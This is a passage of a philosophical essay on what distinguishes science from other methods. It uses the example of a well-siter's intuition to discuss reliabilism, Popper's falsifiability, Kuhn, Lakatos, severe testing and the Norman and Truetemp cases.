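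Her score also applies only to the conditions in which she was tested. If she is unconsciously reading the plants, a ploughed field or a drought could make her method fail. The philosopher William Alston called a process reliable if it would yield a high proportion of truths in the sorts of situation we typically encounter. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, accept this definition for the sake of argument, but they ask who "we" are and whether being tired or drunk counts as typical. Reliability also changes over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) gives Matthew Frise's example that believing the weather forecast is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago. Anyone who calls a method effective therefore has to specify a place and a period as well as a kind of question.

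### One judgement, many methods

Suppose that 60 of the well-siter's 100 holes were in clay, where she was right 57 times, and 40 were in sand, where she was right 23 times. If half the spots in each soil are wet, her skill is 0.9 on clay and only 0.15 on sand. Now she tells a neighbour that there is water under the pear tree, which stands on clay. We could describe the method behind this judgement in three ways. If we call it "intuition" and count everybody's hunches about water, it might do no better than the base rate. If we call it "this woman's intuition", it is right 80 per cent of the time, and if we call it "her intuition about clay soil", it is right 95 per cent of the time.

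Only a repeatable type of process can be reliable, but any single process belongs to many types. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Conee and Feldman raise it against reliabilism. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The events in his eyes and brain happened only once, but they were an instance of seeing, of judging a tree by the shape of its leaves, and of identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, since a window pane is solid. People are generally very bad at the last of these. Until reliabilists specify which type has to be reliable, their theory does not determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

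Conee and Feldman want a general rule for choosing the type, because anyone who knows which verdict they want can pick a type to suit each case. They compare this to saying that a horse won because it was "the suitable type of horse", then looking at the winners to decide what makes a horse suitable. The rule must also give believable verdicts without relying on some other theory. For instance, a reliabilist who recognized only two types, "belief based on adequate evidence" and "belief based on inadequate evidence", would really be judging beliefs by their evidence.

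They find that no existing proposal meets these demands. Everyday categories are too broad. You can tell from a quick glance that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has. Scientific categories are nested. When someone boils a pot of water at sea level, it is equally true that they have boiled water at that pressure, boiled water, and boiled a liquid. A psychologist's description of how Smith recognized the tree could likewise be broader or narrower.

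Choosing the narrowest type avoids the nesting but leads to a stranger result. Suppose Smith recognizes an elm because she knows what elm leaves look like. Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts 54 notches along the edge of a leaf, divides by six, his "tree number", gets nine and declares the tree an elm. If only elms have leaves with exactly 54 notches, then on the narrowest description his process is as reliable as hers. The example is awkward for the effectiveness definition too, because Jones was both calling a tree an elm when its leaf has 54 notches, which is a method that works, and looking for the tree's magic number, which isn't.

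The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies by reliabilists, some of which turn to psychology. Jack Lyons holds that the right type is the complete procedure by which the mind processed the information, together with whatever systematically affects that procedure, such as the light. On this view, the well-siter used a particular method, but nobody will know which one until someone finds out what she responds to. James Beebe had made an earlier proposal of this kind. Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson objected that Beebe's rule either fails to pick out a single type or picks one so narrow that it is reliable exactly when the belief is true.

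Olsson appeals to how ordinary people classify things. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people asked to name a thing nearly always choose a middle level of generality, such as "dog" rather than "animal" or "labrador". Martin Jönsson then showed people clips of characters reaching conclusions and asked how the characters had come to believe them. The viewers mostly chose the same verb, and their estimates of how reliable the characters' processes were correlated with their judgements of whether the beliefs were justified. This is decent evidence about how people talk, but it may not help the well-siter. Most people would probably say that she guessed, and guessing is a bad method, whatever her record on clay.

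Another reply is that everyone has the problem. Juan Comesaña argues that philosophers who judge a belief by the evidence it is based on have to explain what "based on" means, and that doing so raises the same problem. Michael Bishop argues that it arises for anyone who thinks we can justify a belief by knowing that we reached it through reliable reasoning. Tolly, in *A defense of parrying responses to the generality problem*, supports both arguments, while Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, answers Bishop and describes a version of the problem that is specific to process reliabilism. Even if Bishop and Comesaña are right, showing that everyone has the problem does not solve it.

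Goldman's later reply is the most useful one for the effectiveness definition. In it, Henry watches his friend Geraldine sink more than 80 per cent of her basketball shots. He can't describe in any detail how she grips the ball or chooses her angle, but he can tell that she has a fairly reliable way of scoring. Likewise, the neighbours can judge reliability by counting the holes, without knowing how the method works. But Henry still has to decide which shots to count, because Geraldine may be much worse from the far end of the court.

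This problem is manageable for someone who defines science by effectiveness. A reliabilist needs one verdict on one belief, but the effectiveness definition applies to methods, and we can specify the method, the question and the conditions before we start counting successes. The well-siter may have an effective method for clay and a poor one for sand. But if her friends choose the conditions after seeing the results, they could exclude the holes she chose when she had a cold, then the ones near the road, and so on until no dry holes remained.

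### Treatments, predictions and explanations

In 1784 Louis XVI appointed two commissions to investigate Franz Mesmer, a physician who claimed that a vital force runs through all living things and that a healer can direct it. Benjamin Franklin served on one of them, and Antoine Lavoisier largely designed its experiments. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neither the subjects nor the investigators knew whether a given treatment was the supposedly genuine one or a sham. Patients who thought someone was magnetizing them had fits or fainted even when nobody was, while magnetizing them without their knowledge had no effect. The commissioners found no sign of Mesmer's force and attributed the patients' responses to imagination.

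If some of those patients went home feeling better, then Mesmer's sessions were effective at making people feel better, but that doesn't make them an effective way to study the human body. They gave him a false answer about what was passing through his patients, and every fit the patients had must have made him surer of it. The blinded trials were no use as a treatment, but they were a good way to find out whether the fluid did anything. So defining science as whatever method works includes the trials and excludes the sessions. Offit's saying about medicine that works is about treatments, and people who apply it to science can easily miss that they are now talking about ways of finding things out.

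The well-siter's neighbours could make the same mistake. Suppose they trust her so much that they keep digging at her spots long after they would have given up anywhere else. They will strike water more often there, even if her feeling responds to nothing. Her advice would work by getting farmers to dig deep enough, and they couldn't use their count of 80 wet holes in 100 to judge whether she can sense water. To find out, they would have to dig every hole to the same depth.

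Predicting is also different from explaining. Jones can predict which trees a botanist will call elms, but his explanation is nonsense. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus was not moving as Newton's mechanics seemed to require. They could have measured the drift and corrected their tables. That might have been enough to predict where Uranus would be the following year, but it would not have led them to a new planet. The mathematician Urbain Le Verrier instead supposed that an unknown planet farther out was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet had to be. Observers found Neptune on the night of 23–24 September 1846.

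This suggests that explanation can fit into the effectiveness definition, because a good explanation adds to a method's power by answering questions that nobody had asked yet. We can also treat "why is there water here?" as a separate kind of question with its own share of true answers. The well-siter offers no answers to it, so her power there is zero, while the geologist can often say which layer of rock is holding the water. But why-questions are harder to score. Digging one hole settles whether a spot is wet, but finding out why takes much more work, and two geologists might disagree about it for years.

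### Trackers, plumbers and conjurers

The most common complaint about the effectiveness definition is that it counts too much as science. Hunters in the Kalahari can run down an antelope by following its tracks for many hours, often a day or two. Hansson (2018) uses them in *How connected are the major forms of irrationality?* to show how much everyday fact-finding has in common with science. The hunters propose hypotheses about where the animal went and test them against the tracks. If they expect it to head for the waterhole but the tracks lead the other way, they follow the tracks. They also carefully separate what they have seen from what they suppose, and often doubt each other's claims.

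Hansson finds the same habits in mechanics, police officers, juries and a couple, Alice and Bailey, looking for lost keys. Alice argues that the keys must be in the house, because she opened the door with them and has not been out since, but a neighbour calls to say that they are in the front door. Hansson thinks that people in all these practices assume one shared world, separate facts from values and let observation settle disagreements. They listen to criticism from anyone, including the newest trainee, and give up even cherished beliefs when the evidence contradicts them. He says that looking for keys is "certainly not a scientific activity", but he regards the difference as one of degree. The sciences are more systematic and specialized, and scientists care more about general patterns and explanations.

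The biologist Jerry Coyne goes further in *What is "science"?* (2014), a post on his website Why Evolution Is True, where he defends a "broad" use of the word that includes plumbing and car mechanics. A mechanic who suspects a bad fuse has a hypothesis and can check it. Coyne was responding to Pigliucci, who had accused the New Atheists of scientism for stretching "science" to cover any investigation that relies on reason, observation and testing. According to Coyne, Pigliucci defines science as what professional scientists do, while Coyne sees it as a method that anyone can use.

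Coyne takes some of his arguments from a blogger who writes as The Barefoot Bum. The blogger points out that scientists paid for their own work for decades, so public funding can't be essential to science. He also asks what forensic science is if a science has to aim at general theories, since forensic scientists try to establish what happened on one occasion. He compares Pigliucci's definition with defining dining as eating in a restaurant, which would include McDonald's and exclude a good dinner at a friend's house. These are fair objections to defining science by its institutions, but they are less effective against Pigliucci's complaint about the New York subway, that hardly anyone uses the word "science" so widely. Coyne would answer that he doesn't much care about the dictionary, because he is interested in the "methodology held in common by plumbers and molecular biologists".

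That answer shows that broad science is not the same as whatever works. The blogger's definition, which Coyne likes, requires theories that assume no more than they need to and that people could show to be false with observations they can all agree on. A plumber who traces a leak by turning off one valve at a time easily meets those conditions. The effectiveness definition would also include a plumber who just had a feeling about where leaks were and was usually right, but Coyne's reason for including the first plumber, that he reasons as a biologist does, would not apply to the second.

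Someone who holds the effectiveness definition could accept all of this and call fault-finding a small piece of science. A less drastic reply relies on Goldman's notion of power. The plumber can answer questions about the pipes in front of him, while a physicist who studies how fluids flow can answer questions about blood vessels and rivers too. If effectiveness includes the range of questions a method can answer, the physicist's methods are more effective overall, and we get Hansson's difference of degree without a separate condition. This reply works well for the first version of the definition. Under the second version, the plumber is still the best available source on where this pipe is leaking, and it is hard to see why he would not count as the scientist on that question.

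A stage conjurer is effective at fooling people, which is a different aim from finding something out, as treating patients was for Mesmer. But conjurers also know a good deal about where people look and what they fail to notice, and they learned it by trying things on audiences. By the effectiveness definition, that knowledge and the way they acquired it have as good a claim to be science as the tracker's.

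### Failed research and discarded theories

The opposite complaint is that the definition leaves out work that everyone regards as science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a paleontologist who mistakes the thigh bone of an Early Jurassic dinosaur for a mammal's. She is wrong, but she will discuss the bone with colleagues who disagree, and will probably change her mind if their arguments are good enough. Nobody would say that she had stopped doing science. The definition allows for this, because reliability is the proportion of cases a method gets right, and a method can be effective without being right every time. Similarly, when Mercury's orbit also turned out to be irregular, Le Verrier reasoned much as he had about Neptune and proposed another unknown planet, which he named Vulcan, but it did not exist.

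Einstein's general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit, and astronomers had to give up the Newtonian mechanics that Le Verrier had used for both Neptune and Mercury. The physicists of Le Verrier's day failed if we judge them by whether their fundamental theory was exactly true, but their predictions of where the planets would be, including Neptune, were nearly always right to the accuracy of their telescopes. A defender of the effectiveness definition will naturally prefer to judge them by their predictions, which is reasonable, since people used Newton's theory mostly to make them. But someone who counts only predictions can't also credit present-day physicists with having found out what gravity is. And a critic who counts fundamental theories can point out that earlier physicists were just as confident of theirs.

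Careful research that produces only wrong results is a harder case. Suppose a laboratory spends ten years measuring something with an instrument that has a fault nobody could have detected at the time. Every result is wrong, so the method has a reliability of zero. By the effectiveness definition, the staff were not doing science, although they did everything that good physicists do. A defender of this definition can reply that their method was to measure, compare results and look for faults, not just to use that one instrument, and that people who do this usually get things right in the end.

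The generality problem returns here, because almost anyone's method counts as effective if it is described broadly enough. A sloppy colleague down the corridor also "does laboratory research", which is on the whole a reliable way to learn about the world. To count the careful staff's method as effective but not his, the defender needs a reason to describe theirs broadly and his narrowly. The obvious reason is that they looked for their mistakes and he didn't. But that is a fact about how they checked their answers, and it is true even though every answer they got was wrong.

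## Testability as the mark of science

The staff of the laboratory with the faulty instrument were doing science by Karl Popper's standard, even though all their results were wrong. Popper asked whether any possible observation would contradict a claim, not whether the claim is true or how often a method gets things right. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, the English edition of his 1934 German book, Popper (1959) wrote that it must be possible for experience to refute a scientific system.

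His exact definition uses "basic statements", which are reports of single facts, such as "the hole under the pear tree was dry at twenty metres". The class of basic statements contains every such report that does not contradict itself, including false ones and ones that nobody has ever made. In the passage reprinted in Popper's *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), a theory is falsifiable if it divides all of these reports into two groups, neither of them empty. One group contains the reports it permits, and the other contains those that contradict it, which he calls its potential falsifiers:

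potential falsifiers of T = all basic statements b such that T and b cannot both be true

"Every occurrence has a cause" has no potential falsifiers, because no report of a single event could show that the event had no cause. "All swans are white" has many, including every report of a black swan on a particular pond. The theory implies only that its potential falsifiers are false, not that there are any swans on the pond.

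A dry hole twenty metres deep would falsify the well-siter's claim that there is water within twenty metres of the surface under the pear tree. If she leaves out the depth, she can answer every dry hole by saying the water is lower down. Falsifiability also comes in degrees. "Within twenty metres" excludes more than "within fifty metres", and Popper thought a theory is better the more it forbids.

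He chose falsification because a general law covers more cases than anyone can check. No number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. The inference has a simple form:

If T is true, then O will happen. O did not happen. So T is false.

Reasoning the other way, from the success of O to the truth of T, is invalid. Popper concluded that passing a test means only that nobody has yet found a reason to give the theory up, and that it does not prove the theory or even make it probable.

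### From metaphysics to pseudoscience

Popper first proposed the criterion in a 1933 letter to the journal *Erkenntnis*, as a way to separate empirical science from metaphysics. He was arguing against the logical positivists of the Vienna Circle, who wanted scientific statements to be verifiable and called unverifiable statements meaningless. Popper objected that nobody can verify a law of nature, so the positivists' standard would rule out physics along with metaphysics. He thought that untestable statements could still be meaningful and that some had value. Atomism, for example, was a metaphysical idea for centuries, and he thought it became scientific once someone put it in a form that people could test against a rival theory.

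Popper also presented his criterion as a proposal for a convention, not a discovery about what science really is. He asked readers to judge it by how well it cleared up problems about knowledge. Someone who wants certainty from science will reject it, and Popper thought argument could not settle such a difference in aims.

Hansson (2025), in *Demarcating, defining, and diagnosing pseudoscience*, notes that neither the letter nor the 1934 book mentions pseudoscience. But in the lecture published as *Science*, Popper (1957) said he had wanted to distinguish science from pseudoscience since the autumn of 1919. Hansson sees a clear change in what Popper used the criterion for, however Popper remembered his motives. The two uses differ because a criterion that separates physics from both astrology and metaphysics does not show what is wrong with astrology in particular.

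The lecture describes Vienna after the First World War, when students were discussing Einstein, Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler. Popper worked with Adler in clinics for working-class children. He once told Adler about a case that did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings, and Adler explained it at once without having seen the child. When Popper asked how he could be so sure, Adler cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that he supposed this new case made it thousand-and-one-fold.

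Popper suspected that Adler had counted the earlier thousand cases in the same way. If a man pushes a child into the water to drown it, an Adlerian can say that he felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to commit a crime. The Adlerian can also say that a man who dies trying to save the child felt inferior and needed to prove that he dared to attempt the rescue. Popper could not think of any behaviour that Adler's theory couldn't explain. Einstein's theory, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly displaced outwards. Astronomers could check this by photographing the stars during an eclipse and comparing the picture with one of the same stars at night. Einstein would have been wrong if Arthur Eddington's expedition of 1919 had found no displacement. Before Einstein, nobody would have expected a displacement of the size he predicted.

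Adler's experience is close to what people usually mean by expert intuition. Popper objected that Adler would have been just as confident if he had been wrong about the child. Popper did not say that Adler was wrong, and he thought much in Freud and Adler was probably important.

### How an idea arises and how people test it

Under a testability criterion, it doesn't count against a claim that it began as a hunch. Popper separated the question of how someone arrives at a new idea from that of how the idea stands up to examination. He left the first question to psychologists, although he had studied it himself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, his 1928 doctoral dissertation was mainly about the psychology of thought and discovery, and he later said that writing it had convinced him that the study of logic came first.

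Philosophers usually call having an idea the context of discovery and testing it the context of justification, terms that Hans Reichenbach introduced in 1938. Popper thought there was no logical method for having new ideas, and that every discovery contains "an irrational element" or a creative intuition. He quoted Einstein, who said that no logical path leads to the most general laws of physics, only intuition. Popper was interested in what happens next, when a scientist works out the consequences of the idea and compares them with experiments. He described these tests as how people find out that an inspiration was a discovery.

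A geologist who chooses a drilling site because of a dream has done nothing unscientific, provided she treats the choice as a hypothesis and relies on the drilling for evidence. The well-siter, however, treats her feeling as sufficient reason to tell a farmer where to spend his money. Under Popper's distinction, intuition can be a source of ideas, but that does not make it a reason to believe them.

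### Testable claims that nobody has tested

The well-siter makes at least two claims, both testable. One is that there is water at the chosen spot within a stated depth. The other, about her method, is that her feel for water is reliable.

The second claim is harder to test if she says only that in the long run she is right at least seven times in ten. Twenty dry holes in a row would not strictly contradict this, because someone with that ability could have a very long run of bad luck. Popper knew that statements about probability have this difficulty, and he thought people had to adopt a rule about when to reject them. She can avoid the difficulty by predicting that at least fourteen of the next twenty holes will be wet, since thirteen or fewer would prove her wrong.

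These claims are falsifiable even if nobody digs a hole to check them. Falsifiability is a logical relation between a statement and possible reports, and Popper says it does not depend on whether anyone tests the statement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held in his last writings on the subject that a statement can be falsifiable even if nobody could refute it in practice. The criterion therefore admits untested intuition as long as the person says definitely enough what will happen. It also admits bad intuition, because a second woman who is wrong about every field in the district makes claims just as testable as those of a woman who is always right.

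The effectiveness definition would classify these two women differently, though perhaps nobody could tell which was which. The two definitions also disagree about the person who receives true messages from a god on matters no one can check, because her method works but her claims are not testable.

Popper thought scientists must do more than make testable claims. In his view, people who will not expose their ideas to refutation are not doing science, and anyone who declares a theory finally verified has stopped doing it. The philosopher Kirsten Walsh, whom Bárdos and Tuboly discuss, finds three principles in his work. First, a theory must make predictions that could turn out false. Second, its supporters must be willing to test those predictions and to reject the theory if they fail. Third, it is rational to prefer a theory that has survived many attempts to refute it, which Popper called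 a corroborated theory, to one that has not. The well-siter satisfies the first principle. She may satisfy the second, if she would agree to a trial, though nobody has proposed one. The third gives no reason to prefer her theory, because it has not been tested.

### Doctrines that survive their refutation

A common objection is that many pseudosciences are easy to falsify. Astrologers have failed investigators' tests, and almost any long sea voyage contradicts the claim that the Earth is flat. If testability is enough to make a doctrine scientific, both of these doctrines are scientific, since a doctrine must be testable to fail a test.

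Popper replied that a doctrine loses its scientific status when its supporters break the rule that they must accept falsification. He thought this had happened to Marxism. Marx had made testable predictions about the coming revolution, and when they failed, his followers reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree.

This reply deals with the astrologers, but it shifts the criterion from statements to the people who defend them. A statement's logical form determines which reports would contradict it, but not whether its supporters would accept the refutation. Popper wrote in 1934 that we should characterize science by how we treat our theories, since even classical mechanics can become a dogma if people defend it at any cost. So logical form is not enough, and someone also has to look at how the supporters behave, such as what the well-siter says after a dry hole.

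Popper also found it hard to tell whether a theory was testable. He once argued that natural selection came close to saying only that survivors survive, and in 1976 he called Darwinism a metaphysical research programme. Biologists pointed to predictions that had held up in the field and the laboratory, and he withdrew the charge of tautology in a lecture in 1977, but by then it was useful to creationists. As Bárdos and Tuboly describe, both sides in the American disputes over teaching evolution appealed to Popper. After a trial in Arkansas in 1981, the judge ruled that creation science was not science, partly because it was unfalsifiable, while creationists used Popper's earlier view to say the same of evolution.

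### Duhem's problem

The physicist Pierre Duhem noticed that nobody tests a theory by itself. To predict where the stars would appear on Eddington's photographs, astronomers had to assume that the telescopes and cameras were working properly, along with much else. A failed prediction therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the simple inference above:

Suppose a theory T and auxiliary assumptions A₁, A₂ and so on together imply that an observable outcome O will happen. If O does not happen, then the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false.

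When a prediction fails, logic does not show which of the assumptions behind it to give up. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine went further and held that people could in principle respond to a failure by revising any of their beliefs, even mathematical ones.

When the orbits of Uranus and Mercury did not match the predictions of Newton's theory, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that they knew of all the planets. They found Neptune, which explained Uranus's orbit, but Vulcan, the planet they proposed to explain Mercury's, does not exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that falsificationism cannot explain why saving a theory this way is sometimes acceptable and sometimes not.

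That seems too harsh, because Popper had a rule for these cases. An auxiliary hypothesis must make the whole system more testable, or at least no less so. Urbain Le Verrier's new planets both passed, since each gave astronomers a definite object to look for. Both proposals were good science when he made them, although observers found only one of the planets. Popper contrasted such additions with the suggestion by the physicists FitzGerald and Lorentz that moving bodies contract, which they made after an experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether. He thought their hypothesis merely restored agreement with the experiment and had no further testable consequences.

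The rule does not limit how many hypotheses scientists can add to save a theory, though. After failing to find Vulcan, astronomers could propose some other unseen matter near the sun, and then another kind, each of them testable. Newton's theory remained in use until general relativity accounted for Mercury's orbit. Popper admitted that nobody can conclusively disprove a theory, because people can always distrust the experiment. He also allowed scientists to ignore a few stray results, and counted a theory as falsified only when they had found a reproducible effect that contradicted it.

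The rule does quite a good job with wells. If the hole under the pear tree is dry and the well-siter blames the drought, her neighbours can check her explanation by digging again after a wet winter. If she says that doubters standing nearby spoil her feeling, they can keep the doubters away next time. But if she says after each dry hole that the water must have moved, no hole they dig could show that her claim is false.

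### Kuhn on puzzles

Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, thought Popper had mistaken rare events for the whole of science. His essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, edited by Lakatos and Musgrave (1970), describes most scientists' everyday work, which he calls normal science. They take the current theory for granted and use it to solve puzzles. For example, a chemist guesses that an unknown substance contains a rare-earth salt, and then checks. If the guess is wrong, her colleagues blame her and not chemistry. Normal science therefore involves real tests, but they test the scientist's own conjecture rather than the current theory.

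Kuhn agreed that astrology was not a science but rejected Popper's reason, which was that astrologers protected themselves by being vague. Kuhn answered that the historical record contains many definite predictions that failed, and that astrologers admitted these failures. He also saw nothing unscientific in their excuses. They said that few people knew the exact moment of their birth, that the tables of planetary positions were poor and that small errors mattered a great deal. Doctors and weather forecasters still explain their failures in much the same way.

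Kuhn argued that astrologers had no way to use a failure. An astronomer whose prediction went wrong could measure again, look for errors in the old data or adjust the theory, and each of these gave him a definite problem to work on. An astrologer's forecast could have gone wrong for so many reasons that nobody could learn from it how to improve astrology. Kuhn therefore classed astrology as a craft, like the medicine of earlier centuries, and thought it would not have been a science even if the stars did govern people's lives.

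This contradicts the effectiveness definition, since Kuhn would not have called astrologers scientists even if their forecasts had been true. He would presumably have said the same about the well-siter. After hitting a dry hole, the geologist can go back to his logs and ask whether a layer of clay slopes more steeply than he thought. The well-siter knows only that her feeling was wrong, and there is nothing in it to correct. She might still improve with practice, but neither she nor anyone else could say what had changed.

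According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper objected to Kuhn's proposal on two grounds: astrologers do solve puzzles, so Kuhn would have to count astrology as a science, and Kuhn was replacing a rational criterion with a sociological one. The first objection depends on what counts as a puzzle. Working out a difficult horoscope is a technical exercise, but this does not answer Kuhn's observation about failures. The second objection is more serious, because a community could share a theory, set itself problems and agree on the solutions even if the whole subject was mistaken.

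### Lakatos on novel predictions

Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian philosopher at the London School of Economics, criticised Popper's criterion as "rather stunning" in his radio talk *Science and Pseudoscience* (1973), because it lets a theory be scientific with no evidence in its favour and pseudoscientific when all the evidence supports it. He also thought it misdescribed scientists, who have "thick skins" and seldom abandon a theory merely because some facts contradict it. When Newton published his theory of gravitation, everyone knew that it could not properly explain the motion of the moon.

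Lakatos proposed judging whole research programmes over time. A programme has a hard core, such as Newton's three laws of motion and his law of gravitation, which its supporters refuse to give up. Around it they keep a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they change when predictions fail. Duhem's problem is then an ordinary part of research. A programme is progressive if these changes lead its supporters to predict surprising new facts and some of the predictions succeed. It is degenerating if they only invent explanations for facts already known.

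Lakatos's favourite example of a successful prediction was the return of Halley's comet. Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to work out that the comet would come back, and it did, after both men had died. Halley gave only a rough date, around the end of 1758, though Lakatos says he calculated the return to the minute. An amateur astronomer in Saxony saw the comet that Christmas. The prediction was still remarkable at a time when many people took comets for warnings from God. Lakatos contrasted it with Marxism. Marxists had predicted that the working class would become absolutely poorer and that socialist countries would have no conflicts of interest with one another, and they explained each failure afterwards.

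Lakatos's standard brings evidence back in, but judging a programme by it takes a long time. Lakatos thought people should treat young programmes leniently for decades, and he saw nothing dishonest in staying with a degenerating one in the hope of reviving it, as long as its supporters kept the record public. Bárdos and Tuboly point out that physicists waited decades for observations of gravitational waves and the Higgs boson. Halfway through the wait, nobody could have used Lakatos's standard to tell whether those ideas would succeed.

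He would not have counted the well-siter's work as a programme, since she has no theory to develop, and he said that trivial trial and error does not rank as science. But his point about surprise applies to her. She shows very little by finding water where everyone expects it, but the geologist ought to be interested if she repeatedly finds it where he has said there is none, even though neither of them can explain it.

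### Severe tests

Popper's answer to the charge that he ignored evidence was to give each theory a degree of corroboration, a report of how it had stood up to tests and how severe they were. He described a genuine test as a serious attempt to refute the theory. But a farmer may seriously try to prove the well-siter wrong and still use a test that she could hardly fail.

In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo defined severity without reference to anyone's efforts. On her account, a claim passes a severe test if the results fit it and would very probably have fitted it less well if the claim were false. Judging a test of someone's claimed intuition therefore requires working out how often a person without that ability would have passed.

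Suppose the neighbours dig at twenty of the well-siter's spots and find water at fifteen. If a share p of all the spots in the district have water, the chance that someone choosing at random would do at least as well is

P(15 or more) = the sum, for k from 15 to 20, of C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the twenty holes are wet. If half the spots have water, all 1,048,576 possible sequences of wet and dry holes are equally likely, and 21,700 of them contain fifteen or more wet ones. The chance is about 0.02. If four spots in five have water, it is about 0.80. The same fifteen wells are good evidence of skill in the first district and none in the second, where a person choosing at random would find sixteen on average. There she would need all twenty, because even nineteen or more would happen by luck about 7 per cent of the time.

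The formula also gives a woman's chance of reaching fifteen if we know how often she is right and use that rate as p.

| Share of her spots that are wet in the long run | Chance of 15 or more wet holes in 20 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |

In the district where half the spots are wet, fifteen hits severely test the claim that she does better than chance, but not the claim that she is right more than seven times in ten, since a woman who was right exactly that often would reach fifteen in 42 per cent of trials. Failing to reach fifteen would not prove much either. If she were right six times in ten, she would fail 87 per cent of the time, and her neighbours might wrongly conclude that she had no ability.

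These figures are correct only if the holes are independent. If all twenty lie above the same sheet of groundwater, the neighbours have run something closer to one test than twenty. The neighbours must also have chosen her before they saw the results. Suppose fifty people with no ability each try twenty spots in the half-wet district, and everyone talks about whoever does best. The chance that at least one of them finds fifteen or more wells is about 0.65.

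By the same reasoning, Adler's thousand cases were weak evidence. He could fit any child into his theory, so the chance that a new case would seem to confirm it was close to 1 whether or not the theory was true. Stories about the well-siter's successes are nearly as weak if people forget the dry holes. They also fail Mayo's standard, though the fault is in how people keep count rather than in the theory.

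Severe testing is harder to apply to a theory such as general relativity. To work out how often a false theory would have passed, someone has to specify what would be true instead, and there are countless alternatives, most of which nobody has thought of. Mayo answers by breaking large theories into smaller questions, such as whether light passing the sun bends by a particular amount, whose possible errors are easier to list. With wells, the main alternative is luck, and the neighbours can measure how often luck finds water by digging at spots the woman did not choose. Until someone does the digging, her method has passed no severe test, whether she would find water at ten of the twenty spots or at nineteen.

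## Untested intuition and the demand for reasons

Suppose the well-siter would find water at nineteen of those twenty spots, but nobody has dug at any of them. Her method works, though nobody, including her, has a reason to think so. Nobody can confidently place a real method in this cell of the grid. In a fictional case, however, the author can stipulate that the method works, and philosophers have invented several such cases.

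### Norman and Truetemp

Laurence BonJour, an American epistemologist, introduced the example of Norman in *Externalist Theories of Empirical Knowledge* (1980) and used it again in a 1985 book. Norman is a completely reliable clairvoyant about certain subjects, under conditions that usually hold. He has no evidence either way about whether clairvoyance is possible or whether he has it. One day he comes to believe that the President is in New York City, though he has no evidence for or against this. The belief is true, and it came from his clairvoyance under conditions in which that power is completely reliable. Zalabardo (2006), in *BonJour, Externalism and the Regress Problem*, explains that BonJour considers two versions of the story, one in which Norman believes without good grounds that he is clairvoyant and one in which he has no such belief. BonJour thinks that Norman's belief about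 the President is unjustified in both versions, and so is not knowledge.

Hauptli's (2013) *Supplement to Lectures on BonJour's Structure of Empirical Knowledge* describes three other clairvoyants whom BonJour presents before Norman. Samantha has evidence that the President is somewhere other than where she believes he is. Casper has repeatedly tried and failed to confirm his power. Maud's friends have given her massive evidence that there is no such power. All three are right about the President, but they have ignored evidence against what they believe. Norman has no such evidence, so if something is wrong with his belief, it must be that he has no reason in its favour.

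BonJour holds that people have a duty to reflect critically on their beliefs, and that Norman neglects this duty by believing something that, as far as he knows, he has no reliable way of finding out. Suppose Norman also believes, on ordinary evidence, that the Attorney General is in Chicago, and has to bet money on either that belief or his clairvoyant one. BonJour says it would be rational to bet on the belief about the Attorney General, even though the clairvoyant belief could not have been wrong. Similarly, a farmer who can afford to dig only one hole would be sensible to dig where the geologist tells him, even if the well-siter is the better judge.

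In Keith Lehrer's 1990 book *Theory of Knowledge*, a surgeon puts a small device in Mr. Truetemp's head, with a pinhead-sized sensor on his scalp. The blog post *Mr. True-Temp* (2006) reproduces the start of the story. The device measures the temperature and makes Truetemp think of the correct figure. He doesn't know about the device and is slightly puzzled that he thinks about the temperature so often, but he accepts the thoughts and never checks a thermometer. Lehrer says that even when Truetemp correctly thinks it is 104 degrees, he does not know it.

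Like the well-siter, and unlike Norman as described, Truetemp has a steady supply of answers that he could easily check. He has no reason to trust his thoughts, but the surgeon presumably tested the device before implanting it and so does have one, whereas nobody in Norman's story has a reason to trust Norman's thoughts.

These cases divide internalists from externalists. BonJour calls a theory of justification internalist if it requires everything that justifies a person's belief to be accessible to that person, and externalist if it does not. David Armstrong's 1973 account of perception is externalist. He compared a perceiver to a good thermometer. On his account, a belief is knowledge if a law of nature guarantees that the person would hold it only if it were true, even if the person is unaware of the law.

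It is unclear how much weight readers' reactions to Norman should carry. BonJour chose clairvoyance because people tend to assume that anyone who uses ordinary eyesight has reasons to trust it. If Alicia sees a train coming into the station, we expect her to believe that she saw it and that her eyes are reliable, and telling us to suppose otherwise may not change our reaction. Zalabardo calls this "intuition contamination" and argues that clairvoyance has the opposite effect, because most readers are convinced that it doesn't exist and may go on distrusting Norman whatever the story stipulates.

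Wallis, in *Internalism and Irrationality*, replaces Norman's clairvoyance with an unnamed, perfectly reliable process and finds it contentious whether the resulting belief is knowledge. Other readers may disagree. The well-siter is a fairer test than Norman because she may only be noticing the plants, so distrust of the paranormal can't entirely explain a reluctance to say that she knows where the water is.

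### The chicken sexer

Philosophers use chicken sexing, a real occupation, as a third example. In their version, an expert looks at the rear end of a day-old chick and knows whether it is male or female but has no idea how. Horsey (2002) confirms in *The art of chicken sexing* that experts say this about many of their decisions. One expert told a colleague, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

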